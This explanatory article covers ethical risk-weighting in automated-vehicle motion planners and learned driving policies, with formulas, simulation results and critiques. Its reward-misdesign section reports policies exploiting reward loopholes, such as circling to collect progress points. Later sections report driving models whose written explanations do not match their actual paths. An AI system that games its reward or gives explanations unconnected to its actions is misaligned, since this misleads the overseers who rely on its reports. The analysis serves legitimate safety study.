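The model excludes age, sex and quality of life by design, in line with ethics committees' recommendations. This prevents the planner from favouring the young over the old, but also from giving frail people extra protection. For example, the car leaves the same room for an 80-year-old as for a 30-year-old, even though the 80-year-old is more likely to suffer a serious injury at the same delta-v.

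They also excluded property damage, because preventing injury should take priority, and declined to judge whether death is worse than a lifelong disability. Since H counts every injury from MAIS3 upwards equally, two collisions can have the same H even if one is much more likely to kill. A planner that ignores this difference in effect treats death as no worse than a serious injury, and many people would disagree with that.

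Other omissions come from limits on what the car can observe. It has no count of the people in another vehicle, so it treats a bus with 40 passengers as one road user, the same as a car with only a driver.

### Four ways to compare the risks

Once the planner has a risk value for each of the n road users, including the car's own occupants, it calculates four quantities for each path.

| Quantity | How the planner calculates it |
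| --- | --- |
| Total risk, J_B | The sum of everyone's risks, divided by n |
| Equality, J_E | The average difference in risk between two road users, over all pairs |
| Worst harm, J_M | The highest H that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power γ of at least 1 |
| Responsibility, J_R | The sum of each person's risk multiplied by r, their share of responsibility for the danger, which is at least 0 and less than 1 |

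In Geisslinger's dissertation, the risk score of a path is

J_Risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − (w_B/n) J_R,

where each w is a weight. Because the planner subtracts responsibility, it gives less weight to people who caused the danger. A pedestrian with r = 0.5 counts half as much as other people in the total-risk term.

The 2022 preprint describes the same idea but misprints the formula, with J_B in place of J_R. As printed, the two J_B terms cancel out, so total risk has no effect on the planner's choices. The preprint also omits the division by n, so the formula would still be wrong with J_R restored. With three road users, the pedestrian's risk would contribute w_B(1/3 − 1/2)R, which is negative, so the car could improve its score by endangering the pedestrian. The researchers explicitly wanted to prevent this, and the dissertation's formula does.

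#### Why no single quantity is enough

To justify combining the quantities, Geisslinger gives examples in which using only one of them leads to a bad choice. Suppose the first option gives one person a 50% chance of the worst possible harm, a harm of 1, and leaves another person safe. The second gives each of them a 50% chance of a harm of 0.6. The total risk is 0.5 for the first option and 0.6 for the second, so a planner that only minimises total risk chooses the first and puts all the risk on one person.

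A planner that considers only equality can do worse, choosing the certainty that two people suffer the worst possible harm over a 10% chance that one of them is slightly injured, because the first option treats them equally. If it considers only the worst harm, the planner avoids a severe but very unlikely collision even when the alternative is an almost certain collision that is slightly less severe.

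Combining the quantities doesn't necessarily remove these faults. Suppose two people face risks of 3 and 1. The average is 2 and the difference is 2, so with a weight of 1 on each, the score is 4. If the safer person's risk rises to 2, the average becomes 2.5 and the difference 1, and the score falls to 3.5. The planner selects the lower score, although one person is worse off and nobody is better off. With any number of road users, raising the lowest risk lowers the combined score for total risk and equality whenever the equality weight, w_E, is more than half the total-risk weight, w_B. The equal weights in the researchers' first test meet this condition.

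#### Deciding who is responsible

Geisslinger and colleagues assign responsibility on three grounds. The first is breaking a traffic rule. The planner calculates the area that each road user can physically and legally reach, and if a possible collision lies outside a cyclist's area, the cyclist is responsible for it. The second is driving a motor vehicle, which always carries a small share of responsibility because motor vehicles are heavy and fast. The third is being in a position to avoid the collision, as the driver behind is in a rear-end collision.

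The researchers defend this term partly as a matter of fairness and partly as a deterrent. Pedestrians who know that an automated car will always stop might step out in front of it. The term would deter them only if they knew about it and their *r* was high enough to change how the car drives. The researchers leave the values of *r* for others to decide.

The planner may also assign responsibility to the wrong person. Suppose a cyclist swerves over the centre line to avoid an opening car door that the planner's sensors can't detect. The planner would treat the cyclist as responsible and give less weight to their safety. Geisslinger describes a similar problem with a vehicle that reacts to another vehicle outside the self-driving car's sensor range.

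### A limit on acceptable risk

The full score of a valid path also includes comfort and mobility, which mostly means keeping close to a target speed. With only these weights, a large enough gain in speed could outweigh almost any risk. The planner therefore has a maximum acceptable risk, which takes strict priority over the weighted sum. If any paths are within this limit, the planner must choose one of them. If none are, it drops comfort and mobility and minimises the risk score alone.

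Geisslinger demonstrates the risk limit with a car behind a slow scooter on a country road with oncoming lorries. The car overtakes when there is no limit but stays behind the scooter when the limit is 1 in 10 million, although it has no rule about overtaking scooters or keeping a particular distance.

### Overtaking a cyclist

This invented example shows how these parts interact. A car can pass a cyclist closely by staying in its lane, leave more room by moving into the oncoming lane, or wait 20 seconds for a better opportunity. Nobody is responsible for the danger, so the responsibility term is zero. Risks are in units of 1 in 10,000.

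| | Pass close | Pass wide | Wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyclist's risk | 5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Own occupants' risk | 0.2 | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| Oncoming driver's risk | 0 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Sum of risks | 5.2 | 5.8 | 0.3 |
| Average risk | 1.73 | 1.93 | 0.10 |
| Average difference | 3.33 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| Worst harm (0 to 1) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Passing close is better than passing wide on total risk and worst harm, but worse on equality because it puts nearly all the risk on the cyclist. A limit of 3 per person also rules out passing close.

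Without the limit, the choice between passing close and passing wide depends on the power γ. For both, worst harm is about 3,000 times as large as the average risk, so with γ at 1, worst harm would far outweigh everything else in the score. Geisslinger chose γ by experiment to bring worst harm into a range similar to the other terms. If γ is 12, worst harm becomes 2.4 units for passing close and 21.8 for passing wide. With equal weights, the total scores are 7.5 and 24.6, so the car passes close. If γ is 20, worst harm falls almost to zero, the scores are 5.1 and 3.2, and the car passes wide. The value of γ therefore determines whether the cyclist or the people in the two cars bear most of the risk, though an engineer could easily regard it as a technical adjustment to the scale.

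Waiting is safer for everyone, so the car overtakes only because the planner also penalizes delay. With γ at 20, waiting has a risk score of about 0.2, which is 3 lower than the score for passing wide. The car passes wide if the penalty for the 20-second delay is more than 3, or 0.15 per second.

The weight of 0.15 on delay implies a trade between time and injuries. Passing wide instead of waiting adds 5.5 in 10,000 to the expected number of serious injuries, or about one for every 1,800 times the car overtakes. It saves 20 seconds each time, or about ten hours per additional serious injury. Nobody would accept this, which shows how unrealistically high the example's risks are. If they were all 10,000 times lower, the car would save about 100,000 hours per additional serious injury, and people might well disagree about whether that was acceptable. Someone who saw only the weight would have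 difficulty recognising that it involved such a choice.

The planner's penalty for delay grows as the car falls further below its target speed, so it also depends on the cyclist's speed. The planner therefore accepts a greater risk to pass a cyclist riding at 10 km/h than one riding at 25 km/h. Children and older people are often the slowest riders, so they could face the most dangerous overtaking. The limit on acceptable risk reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because speed still affects the choice between paths within the limit.

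### Results in 2,000 simulated scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues compared three planners in 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection for testing motion planners. Some scenarios came from recorded traffic, and researchers had designed others to be dangerous. The standard planner didn't consider risk, the selfish one minimised only the risk to its own car, and the ethical one gave equal weight to total risk, equality and worst harm.

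The researchers looked at the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. The car's own risks were similar with the ethical and selfish planners, but the ethical planner lowered the risks to other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists. In the simulated accidents, however, the total harm to people outside the car was about the same with both planners, which the researchers attribute to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents.

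For his dissertation, Geisslinger repeated the test with different weights, taken from a survey, and with each quantity alone. The table shows the total H over all the simulated accidents. The column for other vehicles is the harm to everyone outside the car minus the harm to pedestrians and cyclists.

| Planner | Own car | Other vehicles | Pedestrians and cyclists | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
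| Standard | 12.30 | 8.63 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.16 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Ethical, survey weights | 9.48 | 4.23 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 4.00 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 4.61 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst harm only | 16.26 | 6.55 | 5.10 | 27.91 |

Most of the improvement comes from considering risk at all. Even the selfish planner cuts total harm by almost half and helps every group, because avoiding a collision usually protects both sides. Replacing the selfish planner with the ethical one reduces total harm by only another 2%.

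The distribution of harm changes much more. Harm to pedestrians and cyclists is 56% lower under the ethical planner than under the selfish one, while harm to the car's own occupants is 6% higher and harm to people in other vehicles is 34% higher. About two thirds of the increase falls on people in other vehicles, although Geisslinger describes the change as a shift of harm from vulnerable road users to the automated car. The ethical planner would therefore violate a strict ban on risk transfer when compared with the selfish planner, but it makes all three groups safer than the standard planner does.

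A planner that only minimises total risk does almost as well for pedestrians and cyclists as the ethical planner, and slightly better for everyone else. This counts against the more complicated formula, but the differences are so small that a few accidents could reverse them.

Adding a limit on acceptable risk of 1 in 100,000 to the ethical planner reduced total harm from 15.21 to 12.00, but tightening the limit to 1 in a million raised harm to 12.73. This increase is probably because the other road users in these simulations follow fixed paths and never react to the car. If the car slows down, the driver behind may run into it, whereas a driver on a real road would usually brake.

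Because nobody in the simulation could react, the researchers left out the responsibility term altogether. Its effect on injuries therefore remains untested.

### Objections to combining ethical principles

After a journal published the planner in 2023, Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) responded in the same journal with *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. As Tolksdorf and colleagues summarise the criticism, the planner takes some ethical principles out of context, and these principles may directly conflict in some scenarios.

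The point about context seems strongest for the worst-harm term. Geisslinger and colleagues base this term on the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that a just society should give priority to its worst-off members. Rawls was writing about a society's basic institutions, which shape people's prospects over their whole lives. It doesn't follow that a car should give priority to whoever might suffer the worst injury in the next two seconds, particularly if that injury is extremely unlikely.

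The principles do conflict, as the overtaking example shows. Geisslinger's dissertation presents such conflicts as the reason for using several principles, since each corrects the others' worst mistakes. This is a reasonable defence of having several terms, but it doesn't explain why adding them up is the right way to settle a conflict, or which weights to use.

### Estimating risk from other people's point of view

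Tolksdorf and colleagues criticize the planner for a different reason, which is that it estimates everyone's risk from the automated car's point of view. They argue that two road users can face different risks because one would be injured more severely or knows less about what the other will do. For example, a car passing through another driver's blind spot has a clear view of that driver and may rate cutting in as safe, but the driver hasn't seen the car and may be surprised.

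They claim that the earlier planner ignores differences in both severity and knowledge. This doesn't seem right for severity, because the planner's harm formula gives a cyclist a much larger delta-v than the car and a separate injury curve. The criticism is correct about knowledge, since the planner doesn't estimate how well other people can predict the car.

The planner pairs the car with each other road user and calculates two risks, the car's and the other road user's. It can minimise the car's risk (egoistic), the other road users' risks (altruistic) or the average of the two (collective), while also keeping the car close to its intended path and speed.

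They tested it in 683 CommonRoad scenarios: 547 at T-junctions, 71 where traffic merges and 65 from recordings of a US highway. They set other road users' uncertainty about the car to low, moderate or high, and ran the collective and altruistic versions at each level. The egoistic version needed only one run because it ignores that uncertainty.

Compared with the egoistic version, the collective version raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. In one T-junction scenario, the egoistic car turned left before another vehicle reached the junction, while the collective car let it pass first. Despite this caution, the collective car travelled an average of about 52 metres per T-junction scenario, almost the same distance as the egoistic car.

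The collective car also drove differently when other people were uncertain about what it would do. In a merging scenario, it accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict its movements well, but slowed down and joined behind them in a larger gap when they couldn't.

The altruistic version performed worst overall. It put the car at much greater risk without consistently making other people much safer than the collective version did.

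These percentages describe the planner's own estimate of risk, not injuries or collisions. A planner that minimises other people's estimated risk should lower it, so the more useful finding is how little the car's own risk rose in return. That finding may not hold on real roads, because the other vehicles didn't react and the researchers set the uncertainty levels by hand. A real car would have to estimate whether a particular driver has noticed it, and models for this are still at an early stage.

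### Choosing the weights

Geisslinger tried to let the public choose the weights through a survey. Each of its nine questions offered two ways to distribute risk between two unnamed people. In one question, the first option gives one person an 80% chance of a harm of 0.6 and leaves the other unhurt. The second gives one person a 70% chance of a harm of 0.4 and the other a 20% chance of the worst possible harm. Both options have the same total risk, so the choice depends on whether the respondent cares more about equality or about avoiding the worst harm.

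After excluding people who had answered too quickly, Geisslinger averaged the weights of 247 participants:

- 53.5% for total risk
- 34.7% for worst harm
- 11.7% for equality

For 81% of participants, some combination of these three terms could reproduce all nine answers, compared with about 7% if people answered at random, so the terms seem to capture much of how people think about such choices. But individual weights varied widely, and Geisslinger calls the average a compromise rather than a consensus. Most participants were men, many were in their twenties, and Germans were heavily overrepresented.

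The weights also don't always keep their meaning in the planner. The survey used worst harm directly, with values such as 0.6 and 1.0, while the planner first raises it to the power γ. Unless γ is 1, a weight of 34.7% no longer represents the preference that participants gave.

Manufacturers may have an incentive to choose different weights that favour the people who buy or ride in their vehicles. Geisslinger and colleagues cite research suggesting that passengers want a car that protects them at all costs. This incentive isn't evidence of the weights in any commercial planner. The European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles prohibit ranking the lives of people outside the vehicle below those of people inside.

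A regulator would find it hard to check compliance by watching a car drive. In individual scenarios, Geisslinger could hardly see any difference between the paths of the selfish and ethical planners, although their effects on pedestrians and cyclists were very different over 2,000 scenarios. The regulator would probably need the planner's weights or results from a very large number of tests. It could also concentrate on unusual situations in which the choice of principle matters most. In some of Geisslinger's scenarios, planners that minimised total risk, inequality or worst harm chose paths that were on average more than 10 metres apart after two seconds.

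## What learned driving systems are trained to avoid

In the Munich planner, an engineer can look up how much weight the car gives to a cyclist's risk. Many newer systems choose their path with a neural network that doesn't list how much weight each risk gets. The network learns a policy, which is a mapping from what the vehicle senses to what it does. Some policies are end-to-end models, which turn camera images into a path without separate hand-designed stages for understanding the scene and making decisions.

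The harms that a learned driving policy avoids depend on how it is trained. Engineers can train it to copy human drivers, reward it for progress and penalize it for crashes, or show it which drives people prefer. Recent systems often combine these methods.

### Copying human drivers

In imitation learning, engineers record human drivers and adjust the network until it gives a high probability to what each driver did. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, maximises the average of

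log π(a | s),

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to the driver's action a in situation s. The formula has no term for harm, so the policy avoids collisions only to the extent that it copies people who avoided them.

Rare dangers barely affect this average. Suppose one example in 100,000 shows an emergency stop, and the policy gives the driver's braking a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.9. The average falls by ln(900)/100,000, or about 0.00007. Raising the probability of the driver's action by about 0.007% in every other example would offset this.

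Fatal crashes are rarer still. At the US rate of one death per 74 million miles, 100,000 miles of recordings would contain about 0.001 deaths. The recordings also contain few examples of how to recover from a mistake. If the policy drifts half a metre from where a human would be, few examples cover its new position, and its next action is likely to be worse.

Some versions of imitation learning penalize a driving policy according to the distance between its path and the human driver's. A path 30 centimetres closer to a cyclist than the human's therefore receives the same penalty as one 30 centimetres further away.

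The policy also picks up human habits. In the recordings of German motorways that Maierhofer and colleagues tested, more than a third of vehicles broke the safe-distance rule, and a policy that copied those drivers would also follow too closely. Developers can filter the recordings. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the chipmaker Nvidia's paper on an end-to-end model, describes annotators who discard clips of illegal or unsafe driving. This filtering removes what the annotators recognise as unsafe, but probably not habits most drivers share, such as passing a row of parked vans at 50 km/h.

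### The price of a collision

In reinforcement learning, the policy tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward for the results. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward it can expect. The designers therefore have to set an explicit numerical penalty for harm.

Suppose engineers give the policy 1 point per kilometre and take away 1,000 points per collision. If it has one collision every K kilometres on average, it earns

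1 − 1,000/K points per kilometre.

A parked car receives no reward, so driving scores higher than staying parked whenever collisions are rarer than one per 1,000 km. Human drivers are much safer than a car that crashes every 1,000 km. Such a car would exceed the US death rate of about one per 119 million km even if only one in 100,000 of its crashes killed someone.

The policy still earns more by crashing less, so this break-even point doesn't predict how often the trained car will crash. The size of the penalty matters when driving more safely means giving up something else, such as speed. Suppose training runs have a fixed duration, and a cautious policy drives at 50 km/h and crashes every 100,000 km. It earns 50 − 0.5 = 49.5 points an hour. A faster policy drives at 60 km/h, crashes every 10,000 km and earns 60 − 6 = 54. Training favours the faster policy, although it crashes ten times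 as often per kilometre. The penalty would have to exceed about 1,800 points for training to favour the cautious one.

A single price also treats a scraped bumper and a dead pedestrian as equally bad.

### Flaws in published reward functions

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving. They studied ten of the reward functions closely, usually with help from their designers.

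In one test, Knox and colleagues compared how reward functions score a car that stays parked and a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Presumably everyone affected would prefer that the car stay parked. The researchers could calculate both scores for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those gave the crash the higher score.

A stricter test adds a successful drive and finds the probability of success, p, at which driving and staying parked score the same:

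G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash),

where G is the total reward. With the prices above, a successful 10 km drive scores 10 and a crash halfway scores 5 − 1,000 = −995. The two sides are equal when p is about 99%, which again works out at one collision per 1,000 km.

None of the nine functions required the car to drive more safely than a drunk American aged 16 or 17, according to a rough estimate of such a driver's crash rate. Even the strictest would approve a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager. (One of the nine came from a racing game, which Knox and colleagues exempt from real-world standards.)

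They list six other faults to look for:

| Fault | Example from driving |
| --- | --- |
| Rewarding a method instead of a result | A penalty for changing lanes discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian |
| Loopholes | A car drives in circles to keep collecting points for progress |
| Missing outcomes | With no term for passengers' experience, the car accelerates and brakes harshly |
| Counting an outcome twice | A collision penalty and a repair-cost penalty both include damage to the car |
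| Tuning by trial and error | Designers adjust the rewards until one algorithm drives acceptably, with unknown effects elsewhere |
| Incomplete description | A paper omits details such as when a training run ends |

At least 13 of the 19 papers rewarded a method. All eight teams that described their design process had used trial and error, and only one of the ten closely studied papers thoroughly described the problem.

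One argument for low crash penalties is that an untrained system crashes constantly, so a realistic penalty might teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that already drives fairly well, or raising the penalty gradually to its true value as the policy improves. Either method would address the problem without leaving a low penalty in the finished system. The papers date from 2017 to 2020 and describe research projects, so their results are not evidence about the rewards in any commercial car.

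Knox and colleagues also suggest pricing every outcome in money, which would remove the need for arbitrary weights. They cite the US Department of Transportation's value for preventing a death, $11.6 million in 2020. But if each kilometre is worth $1 and deaths are the only cost, driving is worthwhile at any rate below one death per 11.6 million km, about ten times the current US rate. A system that uses the official value therefore still needs a separate limit on risk, like the one in the Munich planner.

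### Waymo's combination of imitation and rewards

Imitation works best where examples are plentiful, and rewards can guide the policy where they are scarce. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, combined the two in a research project at Waymo. They used more than 100,000 miles of driving recorded in San Francisco, cut into ten-second scenes, and trained a policy to maximise

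expected total reward + λ × average log π(a | s),

where λ sets the weight on imitation. The reward covers only collisions and leaving the road. If d is the distance in metres to the nearest vehicle, the collision part is min(d − 1, 0), so the policy starts losing points when it comes within a metre. A similar penalty starts a metre inside the edge of the road.

The study compared four methods in simulation. A failure is a scene in which the car hits something or leaves the road. The results below are for policies trained on the hardest 10% of scenes.

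| Method | Failures in hardest 1% of scenes | Failures in all scenes | Distance covered, compared with the human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Imitation with practice in simulation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Rewards only | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation and rewards | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

In the hardest scenes, the combination failed 38% less often than the better imitation method. Across all scenes it did slightly worse, though the difference could be due to chance. It also covered less ground, which may explain some of its safety. A small reward for progress helped it cover more ground with little loss of safety, but a large one made the car less safe.

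The kinds of failure changed too. Lu and colleagues classified 40 failures of the better imitation method and 40 of the combined method. With the combined method, clips of an object at the car's side fell from 16 to 8, and departures from the road fell from 8 to 2. However, collisions after straying into another lane rose from 0 to 7, and hits by other road users after the car left the recorded path rose from 6 to 15. Many of these hits might not happen on a real road, because the simulated traffic replayed recordings and could not react. The lane collisions are harder to attribute to the simulation, because the reward has no term for staying in lane.

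The formula subtracts 1 point per time step for touching another vehicle at any speed and 2 for being a metre off the road, so a collision can score better than swerving onto an empty verge. As written, d measures the distance to vehicles only. If the code did the same, the policy had to learn to avoid pedestrians from imitation alone, although the tests counted collisions with any object.

Later projects often keep this order, training first by imitation and then with rewards. *CLEAR* (2026) starts with an end-to-end model trained on expert driving and uses reinforcement learning in a simulator to learn corrections to its path. *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) still describes reinforcement learning for driving as at an early stage, with unstable training and heavy dependence on hand-designed rewards.

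### Learning from people's preferences

It is often easier to say which of two drives is better than to give either a score. Preference tuning uses such comparisons. In a common version, direct preference optimisation, engineers start with a trained policy π₀ and adjust a copy, π, to minimise

−log σ( β [ log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − log(π(B)/π₀(B)) ] ),

where A is the preferred path, B is the rejected one and σ is the logistic curve, as in the Munich planner's harm formula. Training makes A more likely relative to B, and a larger β keeps the policy closer to where it started.

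When a driving system is trained on raters' preferences between drives, harm means whatever the raters notice and dislike. Suppose they compare a car that passes a cyclist quickly at 80 centimetres with one that waits 20 seconds for more room. If the close pass hits one cyclist in 100,000, raters could watch thousands of clips without seeing a collision, and many might choose the quicker drive. The comparison also records only which drive they preferred, so a rejected drive is recorded the same way whether it was slightly jerky or nearly killed someone.

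The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) concludes that learning from comparisons depends critically on choosing informative pairs and on how well the comparisons reflect people's real preferences. Because human comparisons are also scarce, *VL-DPO* (2026) uses a vision-language model, which processes images and text together, as the judge. The model supplies up to 11 comparisons per scene, while human raters supply three. Tuning on the model's comparisons alone improved a score based on human preferences, but imitating the path that people rated highest improved it more. Combining imitation with the model's comparisons worked better than combining it with the human ones. This suggests that more examples of what not to do can make up for using an artificial judge, although the judge may miss the same rare dangers that people do.

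Some researchers tune the car to one person's taste. *Drive My Way* (2026) adapts a model to the habits of 25 drivers and also tests it on five drivers outside the training data. *Learning Personalized Driving Styles via Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) keeps an imitation term during tuning so that the model retains its original abilities. Tuning for comfort is fairly harmless, but an owner who likes short following distances would impose risk on people in other cars, who have no say in the tuning. Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics of automated vehicles*, oppose a related proposal to give occupants a control for how far the car favours their own safety over other people's.

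### Models that write down their reasons

Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1 generates a short explanation before it produces a path for the next six seconds. A typical explanation might be that the car should move left because a stopped truck is blocking the right side of the lane. Linking decisions to causes is meant to help in rare situations, where there are few examples for imitation learning.

To make the training data, annotators identify what mattered in the two seconds before a decision and then explain how it led to the decision. This order keeps them from citing events that the driver could not yet have seen. People check or write roughly a tenth of the explanations, and other AI models produce the rest. After imitation learning, Nvidia uses reinforcement learning with separate rewards for how well another model rates the explanation, how well the path matches the explanation, and how good the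 path is.

In simulation tests reported by its developer, Nvidia, the model left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters than a version that only produced paths. Nvidia also reports that the reinforcement learning stage improved agreement between the model's explanations and its paths by 37%.

If the explanations are accurate, they could help an investigator tell whether the car misread the scene or followed a bad rule. But a model can produce a sensible explanation that had no effect on its driving. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, notes that some systems generate the text and the path from the same visual information, without making the path depend on the text.

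#### Tests of whether the reasons matter

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested this in four models. They changed a model's explanation, for example by replacing "left" with "right", while keeping the camera images the same, and measured how far the path moved. They then subtracted the movement caused by merely paraphrasing the explanation. For comparison, they also measured the effect of blanking the cameras.

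Alpamayo-1.5, a later version of Nvidia's model, responded most. Rewriting its decision moved its path by an average of 0.64 metres, about a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. Removing the text or replacing it with meaningless characters affected two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, more than changing its meaning did.

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether unedited explanations matched the paths. When AutoVLA's explanation mentioned a left or right manoeuvre, the path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes from one dataset. For Alpamayo-1.5 the figure was 71 of 155, no better than chance. The test may be too strict for small movements, because a car that shifts slightly right in a lane that bends left can still end up to the left. Even so, Alpamayo-1.5's explanations gave readers almost no information about where the car was going.

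*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) reports that on another benchmark, VLADriveBench, Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning shapes its actions, while ORION's does not. This seems to contradict the findings above, although Manalu and colleagues also found that Alpamayo-1.5 responds to the meaning of its text and ORION barely does. VLADriveBench compared stated and actual changes in *speed*, so Alpamayo-1.5 may follow its explanations about braking more closely than those about steering.

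Developers can try to train for accurate explanations. Manalu and colleagues report that the version of Alpamayo-R1 they tested had no reinforcement stage, unlike Alpamayo-1.5. Alpamayo-1.5 responded more consistently to changes in meaning, but was no better at matching stated directions. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes a planner whose reward gives equal weight to faithful reasoning, correct format and closeness to a recorded path, which is still a form of imitation. The reward includes no penalty for a collision, so training could make the planner's explanations more accurate without making it better at avoiding collisions.

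### Safeguards around a learned policy

Engineers can put a rule-based checker between the learned policy and the controls. The checker tests each path the policy proposes against rules such as a minimum following distance. If a path breaks a rule, the car uses a fallback instead, such as braking in its lane. This protects against strange outputs from the policy, and people can inspect the rules.

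An end-to-end model may not produce a list of nearby road users, so the checker needs its own perception system. If both systems learned from similar images, they may well miss the same people.

Needless vetoes are also dangerous. A checker that tests ten paths a second and wrongly rejects one in 100,000 will interrupt the car about once every 2.8 hours. If the fallback is hard braking, relaxing the checker's rules has the same trade-off as raising the braking threshold for pedestrians.

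*Drive the Thoughts* studies a different kind of check, which compares the path with the model's stated reason while the car is driving. The comparison is difficult because the text describes movement relative to the scene, such as passing a truck, while the path is a list of coordinates. The check could catch a car that announces a stop and keeps going, but not one that misreads a red light as green and drives on, because the stated reason, that the light is green, would match the path.

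Collision penalties act during training and add no delay on the road. But they only discourage crashes and can't forbid a path outright, as a veto can. Lu and colleagues' combined policy still failed in 2.59% of the hardest scenes, and they suggest that future work make safety an explicit constraint.

Training on simulated near-crashes deals with the shortage of dangerous examples. To find difficult scenes, Lu and colleagues used a classifier that predicted whether one of Waymo's own planners would have a collision or near miss if it drove the scene again. The classifier selects scenes that were hard for that planner, and another policy may have different weaknesses. Training on too many dangerous scenes can also make a policy worse. A policy trained by behaviour cloning on only the hardest 1% of scenes failed in 6.85% of all scenes, compared with 4.35% for one trained on every scene.

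Training a system on dangerous scenes more often than they occur on the road may also make it brake needlessly. Suppose one scene in 10,000 on the road is dangerous, but engineers raise the share to one in ten for training. The odds of danger in training are then about 1,100 times those on the road. A sight that precedes danger half the time in training, such as a person standing near the kerb, would precede it only about once in 1,100 times on the road. A policy that brakes hard whenever danger seems at least 50% likely would do so every time this sight appeared, unless engineers correct for the difference.

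### Whether examples can teach the reasons

Reed and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that a car can work out correct behaviour from examples, however many it has. Crashes are rare, and no dataset covers every possibility. A car that copies decisions doesn't learn the values behind them, so it has no principles to apply in a new situation. It also can't justify what it did, which matters if a court has to decide who was at fault.

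A car could learn from recordings that drivers sometimes mount the pavement to let an ambulance through. It would not learn whether they did so because the pavement was empty, because the ambulance had its siren on, or because the car behind had done the same. These reasons lead to different behaviour when there is a pushchair on the pavement.

Reed and colleagues therefore want written rules to supervise the learned system, together with an "ethical goal function", a mathematical statement of what counts as good and bad behaviour. Governments would define this function after public consultation and revise it as they gain experience.

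Nvidia's approach is probably the best reply. Its training data include reasons as well as actions, and *Alpamayo-R1* claims that the model learns why an action is appropriate. An annotator could write that the driver mounted the pavement because it was empty, and many such examples might teach the model to check for pushchairs. People who favour learning can add that human drivers also learn mostly from experience, and that a written goal function has all the problems that Knox and colleagues found in reward functions.

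The reply answers the claim about new situations better than the claim about values. More and better-explained examples can improve behaviour in unfamiliar scenes, as Nvidia's simulation results suggest. But Nvidia also warns that imitation can teach a model to memorise common patterns of reasoning or cite causes that aren't in the scene, and Manalu and colleagues' results cast doubt on whether the stated reasons control the car. Examples also can't settle a disagreement among the people who provide them. When the British law commissions asked whether automated cars should ever mount the pavement, most respondents accepted it as a last resort to avoid a collision, while a minority rejected it in all circumstances. If a model were trained on both groups' answers, someone would still have to decide which it should follow.

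Reed and colleagues go too far, however, in concluding that a car can't learn a goal function. Engineers could fit one to the public's choices, much as Geisslinger did with his survey, and a legislature could then approve or change it. The approved function could serve as the reward in training, with a collision penalty and a risk limit chosen by people outside the company.

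## When to brake, swerve or stop

A car has to act on incomplete information even when every kind of collision has an agreed penalty. An object detected on the road ahead may be a person, a plastic bag or a radar error, and the car has to respond before it can tell which. Braking needlessly and failing to brake can both injure someone, so the right choice depends on how likely the obstacle is to be real.

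### The braking threshold

Let p be the probability that the obstacle is real. Let F be the expected harm of braking hard for nothing, and M the expected harm of failing to brake for something real. Braking then has an expected harm of (1 − p)F and driving on has an expected harm of pM, so the car should brake when pM > (1 − p)F, or

p > F/(F + M).

Suppose a needless emergency stop has a 1 in 500 chance of seriously injuring someone, so F = 0.002, and hitting a real obstacle at full speed has a 40% chance, so M = 0.4. The threshold is 0.002/0.402, or about 0.5%, so the car should brake even if 199 out of 200 such shapes turn out to be nothing.

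The threshold moves with the situation, as these invented values show.

| Situation | F | M | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic behind at a normal distance | 0.002 | 0.4 | 0.5% |
| Nobody behind | 0.0001 | 0.4 | 0.025% |
| Lorry close behind | 0.05 | 0.4 | 11% |
| Obstacle so near that braking prevents only a quarter of the harm | 0.002 | 0.1 | 2% |

If the shape has a 5% chance of being a person, the car brakes in normal traffic but drives on when a lorry is close behind. The person in the road loses protection because the lorry driver is following too closely. The designers could leave the lorry out of the calculation because its driver is responsible for keeping a safe distance. The car would then keep the lower threshold for braking, which would protect the person in the road but expose the car's passengers to more of the risk.

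The formula treats braking for a real obstacle as harmless, although the lorry might hit the car in that case too. Including this risk changes the threshold to F/M, which is still 0.5% in normal traffic but rises to 12.5% with the lorry.

A car can also respond gradually. If easing off the accelerator needlessly causes a harm of only 0.0001, but doing so would prevent half the harm from a real collision, it is worth doing whenever the probability of a collision is above 0.05%. The car can slow gently when it is unsure about a shape and brake hard only if the probability rises, as many human drivers do.

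### Why false alarms push the threshold up

A threshold of 0.5% makes sense only if the system's probabilities are accurate. Suppose a fleet brakes hard for 1,000 shapes that the software gives a 1% chance of being real. If ten are real, braking prevents about four serious injuries and causes about two. If the software is overconfident and only one is real, braking prevents about 0.4 serious injuries and still causes about two. Passengers would notice almost no difference between the accurate system and the overconfident one, so the developer has to check how many of the shapes were real.

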